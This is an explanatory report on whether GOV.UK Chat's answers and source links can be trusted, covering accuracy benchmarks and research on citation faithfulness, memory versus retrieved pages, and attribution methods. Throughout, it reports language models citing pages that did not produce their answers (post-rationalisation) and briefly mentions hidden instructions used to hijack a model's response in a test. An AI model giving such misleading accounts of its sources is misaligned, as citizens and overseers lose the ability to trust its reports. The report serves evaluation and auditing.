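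Language models do part of the grading. DSIT's transparency record describes test questions, each with an "ideal answer", and model judges that score factual precision, factual recall, relevancy and groundedness. GDS's testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, asks the chatbot questions and compares its answers with those the testers expected. It can use Amazon's Nova models as judges, so Claude need not grade its own answers. Content designers and subject experts from several departments also review conversations by hand, and automated monitoring of the live service flags possible problems for human review.

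GDS reports that accuracy across all topics rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% in March 2026. It combines expert and automated grading, and assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. GDS says an "inaccurate" answer often addresses only part of the question. So the remaining 10% includes answers in which every sentence may be true, though GDS doesn't publish how many.

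An incomplete answer can be harder for a citizen to notice than a false one. If the chatbot gives 30 days and the page gives 60, anyone who opens the link can see the conflict. But if the chatbot gives 60 days and leaves out carers, the first half of the line on the page seems to confirm the answer. The gap is easier to notice when the chatbot admits it, as GDS wants it to do when GOV.UK covers only part of a question.

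GDS also reports that the chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79 in every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer. Neither figure measures whether the linked pages support the answer. None of the six criteria covers this, and a fact can be correct according to a GOV.UK page that the answer doesn't link to.

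### Eleven general models on GOV.UK questions

The Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, led an independent test of general-purpose models on similar questions. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write 22,066 questions with expected answers based on them. They put a sample of these questions to eleven models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models received each question with a basic instruction but no GOV.UK pages, so the test measured what they had learned in training rather than their citations.

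The scoring splits each model's answer into separate claims, and a judge model decides which of them the expected answer supports. Let *M* be the number of claims the model made, *S* the number that the judge counted as supported, and *N* the number of facts in the expected answer. Then:

precision = *S* / *M*

recall = *S* / *N*, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

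Mean scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi-K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The medians were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96, because most answers were good and a minority were very poor. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the time.

Majithia and colleagues had a good reason to use expected answers rather than whole pages. GOV.UK pages contain many conditions, such as separate rules for people under 18 and for people who aren't British citizens, and a judge given the whole page would have to work out which ones apply to the person asking. But the model that wrote the expected answers had to do the same, and if it left out a condition, the benchmark would not penalise another model's answer for the same omission.

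The recall formula can also miss an omission when the expected answer is complete. Suppose the expected answer contains the two facts about the grant, and a model replies that there is a deadline and that it is 60 days. The judge could count both claims as supported, which makes *S*, *M* and *N* all 2. The answer then gets a perfect score without mentioning carers.

Majithia and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that claims rarely overlapped like this, and that the judge's verdicts mostly matched people's. The results for Claude 4.5 Haiku are hard to reconcile with both findings. On average, it made about 17 more claims than there were facts in the expected answer, yet a mean score of 0.87 is possible only if at least 77% of its claims counted as supported. With ten expected facts, for example, that would be about 21 supported claims out of 27. Either many claims repeated the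 same fact, or the judge marked claims as supported when the expected answer didn't contain them. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model and one of the eleven being tested.

GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions. The Open Data Institute's figures can't confirm or refute this, because an answer with half the necessary facts would earn partial credit under the Institute's formula but count as inaccurate under GDS's rule.

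The individual errors are more informative than the averages. The Open Data Institute reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave a user the false answer that they would need a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B's mistake was more like the one about carers. It gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without requesting the charity's legal form, though the charity's return and deadline both depend on it.

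## Whether the cited page produced the answer

Reading a linked page can't show whether GOV.UK Chat used it to write the answer. To find out, someone has to change what the model receives and see whether the answer or the link changes too.

### A definition in three parts

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page had a causal effect on the statement. Someone with access to the logs can check whether the system retrieved the page, and a reader can check whether it supports the statement. The causal effect is harder to establish because the system could give the same answer with the same link whether or not the page influenced the answer.

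Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then picked a document that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalisation. A reader would notice it only if the model chose a poor source, for instance a document about Berlin's nightlife cited because it contains the word "Berlin".

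By this definition, a link can correctly identify the page the model used and still be unfaithful. If the model misread the line on the grant page and told a carer "carers have 60 days", the page caused the statement but doesn't support it. The link would still help an engineer find the fault. The definition also covers only the pages that the model cites. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives a worked example in which one cited source had only a weak influence on the answer, while seven uncited sources changed it.

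Wallat and colleagues don't offer a single test for causal effect. They propose two conditions that every faithful citation must meet:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited page, the model should either make a different statement or arrive at the same one by another route, such as another page or its memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant pages and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

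The condition about altering the page is weaker than it looks. Suppose a tester changes 60 to 75 in a private copy of the grant page. If the chatbot now answers 75, the page affects the answer. If it still answers 60, the model may never have used the page, or it may have used the page before the edit and fallen back on memory afterwards. The condition permits this fallback, and the tester can't tell from the output which happened.

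### When memory and the page agree

Suppose a model can state the new limit without any page in view, because it learned the limit in a recent round of training, and the search also supplies the grant page. Either the training or the page would have been enough to produce "60 days". Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an outcome has more than one cause and each would have been sufficient by itself. If two neighbours report the same fire, the fire engine would still have come if either one had not called, but it would be odd to conclude that neither call brought it.

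Removing the page and asking again wouldn't show whether the model originally got its answer from the page or from memory. The model would still answer "60 days", but it may have copied the number from the page the first time and relied on memory only when the page was gone.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, edit the pages instead of removing them. They take a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. They count the claim as coming from the passages if the model gives the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original. They argue that this works better than removing a passage, which takes away support for every possible answer at once, because an edit forces a choice between two answers. When they removed passages one at a time to identify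 which claims came from memory, they scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Editing the passage has its own drawback, because it creates a conflict between the page and the model's memory that wasn't there when the citizen asked. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, could make without any passages, and it followed the edited passage in 191 of them. So knowing a fact didn't usually stop the model from deferring to a page, but this doesn't show which source it used before the edit, when its memory and the page agreed.

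It may be impossible to tell from a model's output whether the cited page produced the answer. Abbas and colleagues looked at how confident each model was in the disputed number while the passages were in view. For five of the six models, that confidence was no better than chance at showing whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. When a page in the input agrees with the model's memory, both make the same words more likely.

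### The invented grant before and after April

In April, the general limit for the invented grant rose from 30 days to 60. The table shows three answers to a citizen who isn't a carer, each with a link to the grant page.

| When the citizen asks | Limit on the page | Answer | Origin of the answer | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After April | 60 days | 60 days | The page | Yes |
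| Before April | 30 days | 30 days | Training | Yes |
| After April | 60 days | 30 days | Training | No |

The answer from before April is correct and the linked page confirms it, so it would pass an entailment check and get full marks for citation recall and precision. After the rule changes, the search supplies the new page. If the model's answer never depended on the page, it will still be 30 days, now with a link to a page that contradicts it.

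Faithfulness matters to the government even when the answer is right, because GDS chose RAG so that changing a page would change the answer. If the model answers from memory, changing the page won't change the answer, and nobody will notice until a rule changes. The citizen who asked in March was unaffected, because they had the correct deadline and a good reason to believe it. But the same system would have got top marks that month on tests of accuracy and support, even though it was about to start giving people the wrong deadline.

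The March answer doesn't make the later mistake certain. A model may answer from memory when the page agrees with it, yet follow the page when the two differ, as Qwen2.5-7B usually did. The risk to a service therefore depends on how often models repeat an old rule when the page they are given states the new one.

Models can certainly recall outdated rules from their training. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German laws that had changed after the models' training ended. For example, tenants objecting to a notice of termination used to need a signed letter, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. Without retrieval, the models did much worse on questions like this. Supplying the version of the law in force at the relevant date improved their answers substantially.

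*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, using dated official sources. Four open models followed the up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. This suggests that the wrong answer after April should be uncommon if the search finds the current page.

Abbas and colleagues found that models stuck to memory more often: across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. The rate depended on how far the edit moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to believe an absurd date is good judgement. But a change from 30 days to 60 is plausible, so the 4.6% figure is the better guide. A larger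 model from the same family, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), had a rate of 8.5% for the smallest edits.

The models cited passages for these claims almost as often as for the rest. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory. The edit had removed the original value from every passage, so none of the cited passages contained the model's number. For example, Abbas and colleagues changed the date in passages about the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that the empire began in 1037, but cited two of the edited passages. This is like answering "30 days" with a link to a page that gives 60.

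Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checks couldn't pick out the claims a model made from memory. They attribute this to the model choosing a citation that agrees with the answer it remembers. That fits the March answer about the grant, where the page and the answer match and a support check would find nothing wrong, but not their own experiment, in which no passage contained the model's number. In the experiment, the small entailment models they used as checkers missed a contradiction. A checker that compared the numbers properly should catch "30 days" beside a page that gives 60.

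In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave a more helpful answer, which included the edited value, the value it had learned, and a warning that the source might be wrong. A chatbot that answered "60 days, although the limit used to be 30" would help a citizen who remembers the old rule.

A tester could also wrongly conclude that the model answered from memory. In their first attempt, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the original year. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. The same error could occur in a test of GOV.UK Chat if the page description that the model receives with the text still mentioned 30 days.

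### A faithful link to an old page

Faithfulness doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the model has learned the new 60-day deadline, but the search returns only the old announcement, which gives 30 days. If the model follows the announcement and links to it, the link meets all three parts of Wallat and colleagues' definition, but the citizen gets the wrong deadline.

The main problem Ahmed and colleagues found was that an out-of-date document can make a model abandon a correct answer. They took questions that models answered correctly without any document, then added an out-of-date document to the prompt. A Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GDS's instruction to rely on GOV.UK guidance should likewise make the model more likely to repeat an old rule from an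 old page, though less likely to repeat one from memory.

Putting a date on the page may not help much. Ahmed and colleagues gave large models the same old evidence but dated the question either to when the evidence still applied or to when it no longer did. Changing only the date changed few answers. When they added an end date for the evidence to the prompt, the larger Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases. A line on the announcement such as "This limit applied until April" would probably help more than its publication date.

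### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text can attract a citation. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically for RAG. The test works like this:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and marks which passage each phrase rests on.
2. The researchers take a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
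3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in view.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same phrase.

The new answer contained the original phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random passage from elsewhere, 57% when it was a retrieved passage the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

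Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

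They also added a control that the original test lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract the rate at which this happens:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

P(cite | planted) is how often the model cites the passage when it contains the planted words, and P(cite | control) is how often it cites the same passage without them. The difference, Attr, is the share of cases in which the planted words caused the citation.

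The control matters a lot for some versions of the test. The next table compares planting in a retrieved passage the model had not cited with planting in one it had already cited for another sentence.

| Dataset | Uncited passage: planted | Control | Attr | Already cited passage: planted | Control | Attr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 0% | +9.1 | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 |
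| HAGRID | 14.8% | 0% | +14.8 | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 0% | +2.9 | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 |

For an uncited passage, the control has to be zero. Removing the four planted words restores the original input, and Khan and Bhuyan ran the model so that the same input always gives the same output. The model didn't cite the passage for the claim in that output, so the planted words account for the whole effect.

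The rates of 79% to 90% for passages that the model had already cited are an artefact of how Khan and Bhuyan chose the passages and counted citations. They chose passages that the answer already cited and counted a citation anywhere in the answer, so the control rate is 100%. Planting the words made the model less likely to cite the passage. When they counted only citations for the claim that the words came from, they found an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

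Wallat and colleagues measured their 57% on uncited passages, so a control would probably have been close to zero there too, as long as Command R+ gives much the same answer each time. The 57% is still about four times the highest rate for the Qwen model. One reason may be that Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, whereas Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one per sentence. Some of the 57% could be citations added alongside the original, which are less serious than citations that replace it.

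Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether training a model to give correct answers also improves its citations. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None did reliably better than the original, and one, R-Search, did 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The result makes sense because the rewards depended on the answers and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, but never on the citations. For the same reason, the rise in GOV.UK Chat's accuracy from 76% to 90% is not evidence that its links became more faithful.

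### Reading a moved citation

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, but the planting test can't establish that. In the Joker example, the model first cited the article about Heath Ledger and may well have read his name there. The article was still available after the planting, so the model may have read the name there again. The citation changed, but nothing in the experiment shows that the answer came from memory. The test also doesn't measure how many citations are unfaithful when nobody has tampered with the passages.

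The test does show that four matching words can determine which passage the model cites, even when the passage is about something else. At least in these models, then, a source link is weak evidence of what produced the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model instructed to answer from the passages might be right to cite this one, since it did contain part of the claim once they had added the words. They didn't check by hand how often this reading fits. It is hard to defend when the added words are "Heath Ledger plays the", which break off before the role. But if a tester added "You have 60 days to apply for the grant" to a page about passports, the page would support an answer giving that deadline, even though the sentence is out of place there.

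A citation that stays the same can also be misleading. If the model got "60 days" from its training data and chose the grant page because of its title, a few words on the passport page might not change that choice. The link would then pass the test even though the grant page hadn't produced the answer.

A low support score doesn't show that an answer came from memory either. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 for "citation faithfulness" on scientific questions, and infers that frontier models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. But the score measures how well the cited text supports the answer. The unsupported claims could have come from memory, a passage the model read but didn't cite, or a misreading of the cited passage.

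### Inside a model as it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of citations inside a model. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model whose internal calculations anyone can inspect and change. They gave it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and ran each one twice. In one run, the model also received a relevant document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it received an irrelevant sentence with a similar structure. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

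They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to cite. At the end of the answer, the model can open a square bracket to start a citation or write a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly it preferred the bracket, and calculated:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

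"Clean" is the preference in the run with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the preference with the irrelevant one, and "patched" is the preference after copying. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the citation, and 0 means they made no difference.

Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on matching names. Early in its calculations, the model detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Many other components contributed, and disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore most of it.

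The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most important. One would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss also amplified the components involved in citing, which recovered more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering.

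This is good evidence, but not proof, that the two processes are partly separate in this model, since van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced the answers. They studied one small model, mostly with a single one-sentence document, and inline citations may work differently from GOV.UK Chat's separate list of sources.

Matching names is also a sensible place to start, since a document about Uganda is more likely than most to give its capital. It works less well when several pages share a name. The grant page and the old announcement would both match a question about the grant, so the model couldn't identify the source of its answer by matching alone. The planting results fit this account, since planted words attracted more citations in passages retrieved for the question than in random ones. The figures were 57% against 12% for Command R+, and 14.0% against 10.8% for the Qwen model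 on NQ.

### Tests on frontier models

No published study appears to have run the planting test on a current frontier model, or to have edited the pages given to such a model and tracked its citations. Command R+ dates from 2024, and the other models in these citation experiments have at most 14 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues found that larger models in one family tended to rely more on memory, but warn that nobody has tested whether the trend continues. Outsiders can inspect Llama's internal values but not those of Claude, the model behind GOV.UK Chat. But planting and editing only require control over the pages the model receives, so GDS could run both tests itself.

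Several recent studies test whether frontier models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training, though they don't look at citations. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a false sentence before factual questions, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the prompt included an instruction to use only the document, all three followed it every time. Without the false sentence, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 62%, so the sentence didn't always replace a correct answer. But the models also followed it almost every time on the best-known facts.

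The models followed the false sentence less often when it came after their own answer in the same conversation. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time in this case, and GPT-5.5 84.0%. This could matter for GOV.UK Chat, which sends the model the citizen's earlier messages and may also send the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot has already said "30 days", it may be less likely to change its answer to 60 days when the search finds the right page. Jeripity Venkata didn't test whether an instruction to use only the document would prevent this.

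In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used harder questions on health, psychology and economics, and kept only those that all five of their models could reliably answer. They then gave the models convincing documents that supported a wrong answer. The models usually adopted it, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own answers more often than the other three. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. If a government chatbot behaved the same way, a citizen would usually see one deadline, with no sign that the model would have given a different one without the cited page.

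Current models can also follow outdated pages. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after receiving a single outdated document. In those 74 cases, a link to the document would have correctly identified the source of a wrong answer.

*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) is the closest test of a recent model's citations. They recorded GPT-5.4 as it searched the web and answered everyday questions, then found pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page in each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. With everything else unchanged, the model cited the page an average of 0.5 more times per answer when the page had headings and lists. It was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to cite the page at all, though this difference could be due to chance. In one pair, both pages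 said that a passport must be valid for six months. The model never cited the rewritten page in its prose version but did cite it in the structured version.

Selvam and Ghosh say they measured which pages get visible credit, not which pages the model relied on. The rewriting also changed some wording, so layout may not explain the whole effect. Still, the result suggests that how often a fairly recent frontier model cites a page depends partly on things other than the page's facts. When they reran the model on exactly the same input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed. To run the planting test on its own chatbot, GDS would therefore have to ask each question several times, with and without the planted words, before it could say the words had changed a link.

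## Ways to trace an answer to its sources

Khan and Bhuyan found that four planted words can change which page a model cites, so a model's own source list is weak evidence of what it used. Researchers can instead trace an answer by removing passages to see whether the answer changes, measuring signals inside the model, or searching the text it was trained on. Developers can also build the system so that each statement comes with an exact passage.

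### Removing passages

Most later work on tracing uses *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) for comparison. The method works like this:

1. The software splits the retrieved text into pieces, usually sentences.
2. It removes pieces at random, each with a probability of one half.
3. It gives the model the question, the remaining pieces and the original answer, and reads off how likely the model would have been to write that answer.
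4. It repeats this with new random selections, usually 32 times in all.
5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the probability from which pieces were present.

If *p* is the probability of the original answer, the formula is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first piece is present and 0 if it isn't, *w*₁ is that piece's score, and *b* is the value when every piece is removed. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, which is why 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

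Suppose the chatbot answers "60 days" after receiving two passages, the current grant page and the old announcement that gives 30 days. Each passage can be included or left out, which makes only four combinations, so the software can try them all. The probabilities below are invented.

| Passages present | Probability of "60 days" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | −2.20 |
| Grant page only | 90% | 2.20 |
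| Announcement only | 5% | −2.94 |
| Both | 81% | 1.45 |

Adding the grant page raises the log-odds of "60 days" by about 4.4, with or without the announcement, so its score is about 4.4. The announcement's score is about −0.75 because it makes "60 days" less likely. A list of sources would not normally show that a page had this effect.

With these scores, a service could say, "The chatbot was much less likely to give this answer without the grant page." This is a causal claim based on a test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also checked the method on cases where they knew the cause, by hiding instructions in the text that hijacked the model's response. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential piece of text more than 95% of the time.

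The method has a known weakness with passages that repeat the same information. Suppose two passages give the new limit, and either one alone raises the probability from 10% to 90%. The best-fitting formula then predicts 96% with both passages and 75% with one, although the probability is 90% in either case. Testing the formula on a few combinations left out of the fitting would reveal the error. ContextCite can also miss a source when one part of an answer follows from another. If the chatbot writes "You have 60 days, so your deadline is 30 May", the date may get no source, because the software leaves "60 days" in the answer when it removes the page.

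A low score is also hard to interpret when the model can already answer from its training. If the model gives "60 days" 90% of the time with no passages and 95% of the time with the grant page, the page's score is only about 0.75, although it supports the answer as well as before. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) ranked passages with ContextCite and three other methods, trained the models on some of the same material, and ranked the passages again. The two rankings agreed only moderately, scoring 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. The scores were also almost useless for identifying which passages had been in the training material, with a best result of 0.52 when guessing would give 0.5.

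Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a fault. But if a model can now answer without a page, a lower score may correctly show that removing the page makes little difference. It would still be wrong to conclude that the page is irrelevant.

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and one set of runs covers every sentence. Other removal methods can also be slow. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM, which handles long inputs, takes hundreds of seconds per answer.

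Removing each piece of the prompt in turn takes one run per piece. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt, as long as the model's output changes smoothly enough when pieces fade out of the input. The number grows instead with the accuracy required, in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs. They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations. It estimates the effect of removing one piece at a time, so it would still give low scores to two pages that both state the limit.

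### Signals inside the model

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called MIRAGE, which traces individual words. It first compares the model's predictions for each word of the answer with and without the retrieved passages:

*m* = KL(predictions with passages ‖ predictions without)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. For a word like "the", *m* will usually be small. But if the model would have written "30" without the passages and wrote "60" with them, *m* is large. For each word with an unusually large *m*, MIRAGE then scores every word in the passages:

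*a* = ‖∇(*p*("60") − *p*("30"))‖

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for "60" over "30" would shift if the numbers representing a word in a passage changed slightly. If the highest scores are on the grant page, MIRAGE cites that page. If a citizen asks, "Why 60 rather than 30?", a service could then say which words on the page most affected the choice, which comes close to answering the question.

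MIRAGE needs two ordinary runs of the model plus a more compute-intensive backward calculation for each selected word. Whoever runs it must also have the model's parameters (its weights). Qi and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

MIRAGE's results agreed with people's judgements 83.4% of the time without tuning and 86.7% after tuning on 142 examples. But those people judged whether each document supported the answer, so the agreement doesn't show that MIRAGE found the documents that caused the model to give that answer. In one example, a model wrote that entering a code can *prevent* false alarms and cited a document saying that a code can *stop* the siren. MIRAGE found no source for the claim. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. But if the model made the claim because it misread the document, a method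 for tracing causes should have identified that document.

Using attention weights takes less computation. These weights govern how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next, but simply averaging them gives unreliable results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses removal experiments to learn which weights to rely on. This learning takes about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite needs to trace 2,000 answers. After that, tracing an answer takes less than half the time of a single run and works about as well as removing passages many times. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces long conversations with AI agents, reports a similar gap, with 64 runs per trace for ContextCite and one for attention-based methods.

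A model's internal values may also help show whether an answer came from its training or from a retrieved page. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on these values in three open models. The best scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They built the training examples so that only one source could supply the answer. Either the model knew the fact and they had deleted it from the passage, or the passage contained it and the model had failed to recall it in tests. The result doesn't settle cases where the page and the model's memory agree, because nobody knows which source the model used. The wording of the examples may explain some of the success, since classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67.

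*FACTUM* (2026) combines four measurements of a model's internal activity to detect false citations in long answers, and it outperformed earlier detectors. Correct citations were associated with strong activity in the feed-forward layers, which researchers often link to stored knowledge. A model that draws on its training may therefore still cite correctly.

Findings from simple tests may not transfer to harder ones. Van Dort and Heuss used one-sentence documents to find the components behind citing, then amplified those components on questions that needed several documents. The share of responses that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

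### Tracing an answer to the training data

If removing every passage leaves "60 days" unchanged, the model can produce the answer from training, but this doesn't show which training document it learned from. Worledge and colleagues' test of retraining the model without a particular document would show this, and influence functions estimate its result without the retraining:

influence ≈ ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ (−∇*L*)

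Here −∇*L* is the direction in which the document pushes the model's parameters, and ∇*f* is the direction that would make the answer more likely. A document has a large influence if the two point in similar directions after *H*⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. *H* has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has about 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

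Some newer methods come with proofs of their accuracy but require far more computation. Liaw and colleagues built theirs on a method that requires repeated training runs, and halving its error takes about four times as many runs. Even one training run of a large model is far beyond the budget for checking a chatbot's answers.

Matching text takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds identical stretches of text in the training data within seconds. But a match doesn't prove that the model got its answer from that text. "Apply within 60 days" may appear on thousands of pages about other schemes. The model could have learned the grant's limit from a news article that worded it differently, which a search for identical words would miss. Or it could have copied the sentence from a page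 that the chatbot's search supplied with the question. A service could say only that the same wording appears in the training data.

Both approaches need the training data, and influence functions also need the model's parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish either for their commercial models. A government could ask its supplier to run the analysis, but couldn't repeat it independently.

### Tying the text to its source

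The system can choose passages first, then start a fresh request to the model that contains only those passages. This takes one extra request and works with hosted models. The service could then use its logs to show that the model received no other GOV.UK sections when it wrote the answer, but it still couldn't say that training had no influence.

Narrowing the input can improve answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences a model had relied on, then had the model answer again with only those sentences. Its scores rose on two sets of questions, probably because the input contained less irrelevant text. But if the selection leaves out the rule for carers, the model can't recover it from the passages when it answers again.

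Another design requires exact quotations, which software can check by searching the page for the same words. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting them. The first only instructs the model to quote. The second restricts the model's choice of each next word so that it can only copy from the document. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces inexact quotations with the closest passage. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on three sets of questions. The first number in each cell scores the choice of document and the second scores the choice of passage, both out of 100.

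| Method | ASQA (general facts) | BioASQ (biomedical) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Restricted copying | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Correction afterwards | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |

Finding the right passage was much harder than finding the right document. Both stricter methods helped Qwen find passages, but they didn't always help the other model, Gemma-3-12B. On the biomedical questions, Gemma's passage score fell from 28.8 with instructions alone to 20.9 with correction afterwards.

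The passage scores probably make the quotations look worse than they were, because they measure overlap with the passages the researchers expected, and another passage might support the claim equally well. GPT-5.4 generally rated the quotations highly for support. Other problems are harder to excuse. On the biomedical questions, which came with five documents each, 81.8% of citations went to the first two. On ASQA, around 40% of attempts under the stricter methods failed even after three retries, and the system returned a message that it couldn't answer. Yes-or-no questions, such as "Can I apply by post?", got the fewest citations.

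Restricted copying requires control over the model's choice of each word, which normally means using a model with open weights. Correcting quotations afterwards needs only the text, so it also works with a hosted model. Some suppliers now handle quotations themselves. Anthropic's Citations feature, added to its developer interface in 2025, attaches passages from the supplied documents to statements in the answer. Software copies each passage from the document, so the model can't invent a quotation.

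A service that checks quotations can truthfully say, "These exact words appear on the linked page," but the check doesn't show that the words caused the answer. Yeginbergen and colleagues had the model write each claim before its quotation, so it may have picked quotations to justify claims it had already written, which is called post-rationalisation. Asking for the quotation first would put the relevant line in the model's context before it answers, but the model could still select a line to fit an answer it was already likely to give. An exact quotation can also leave out the part of the line that a carer needs.

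### What a government could run on a hosted model

GDS can't use MIRAGE, learned attention weights or internal classifiers on GOV.UK Chat because it doesn't have access to Claude's internal values. Running Claude's answers through an open model wouldn't solve this. Qi and colleagues warn that forcing a model to reproduce an answer it wouldn't have generated itself would probably make the results invalid.

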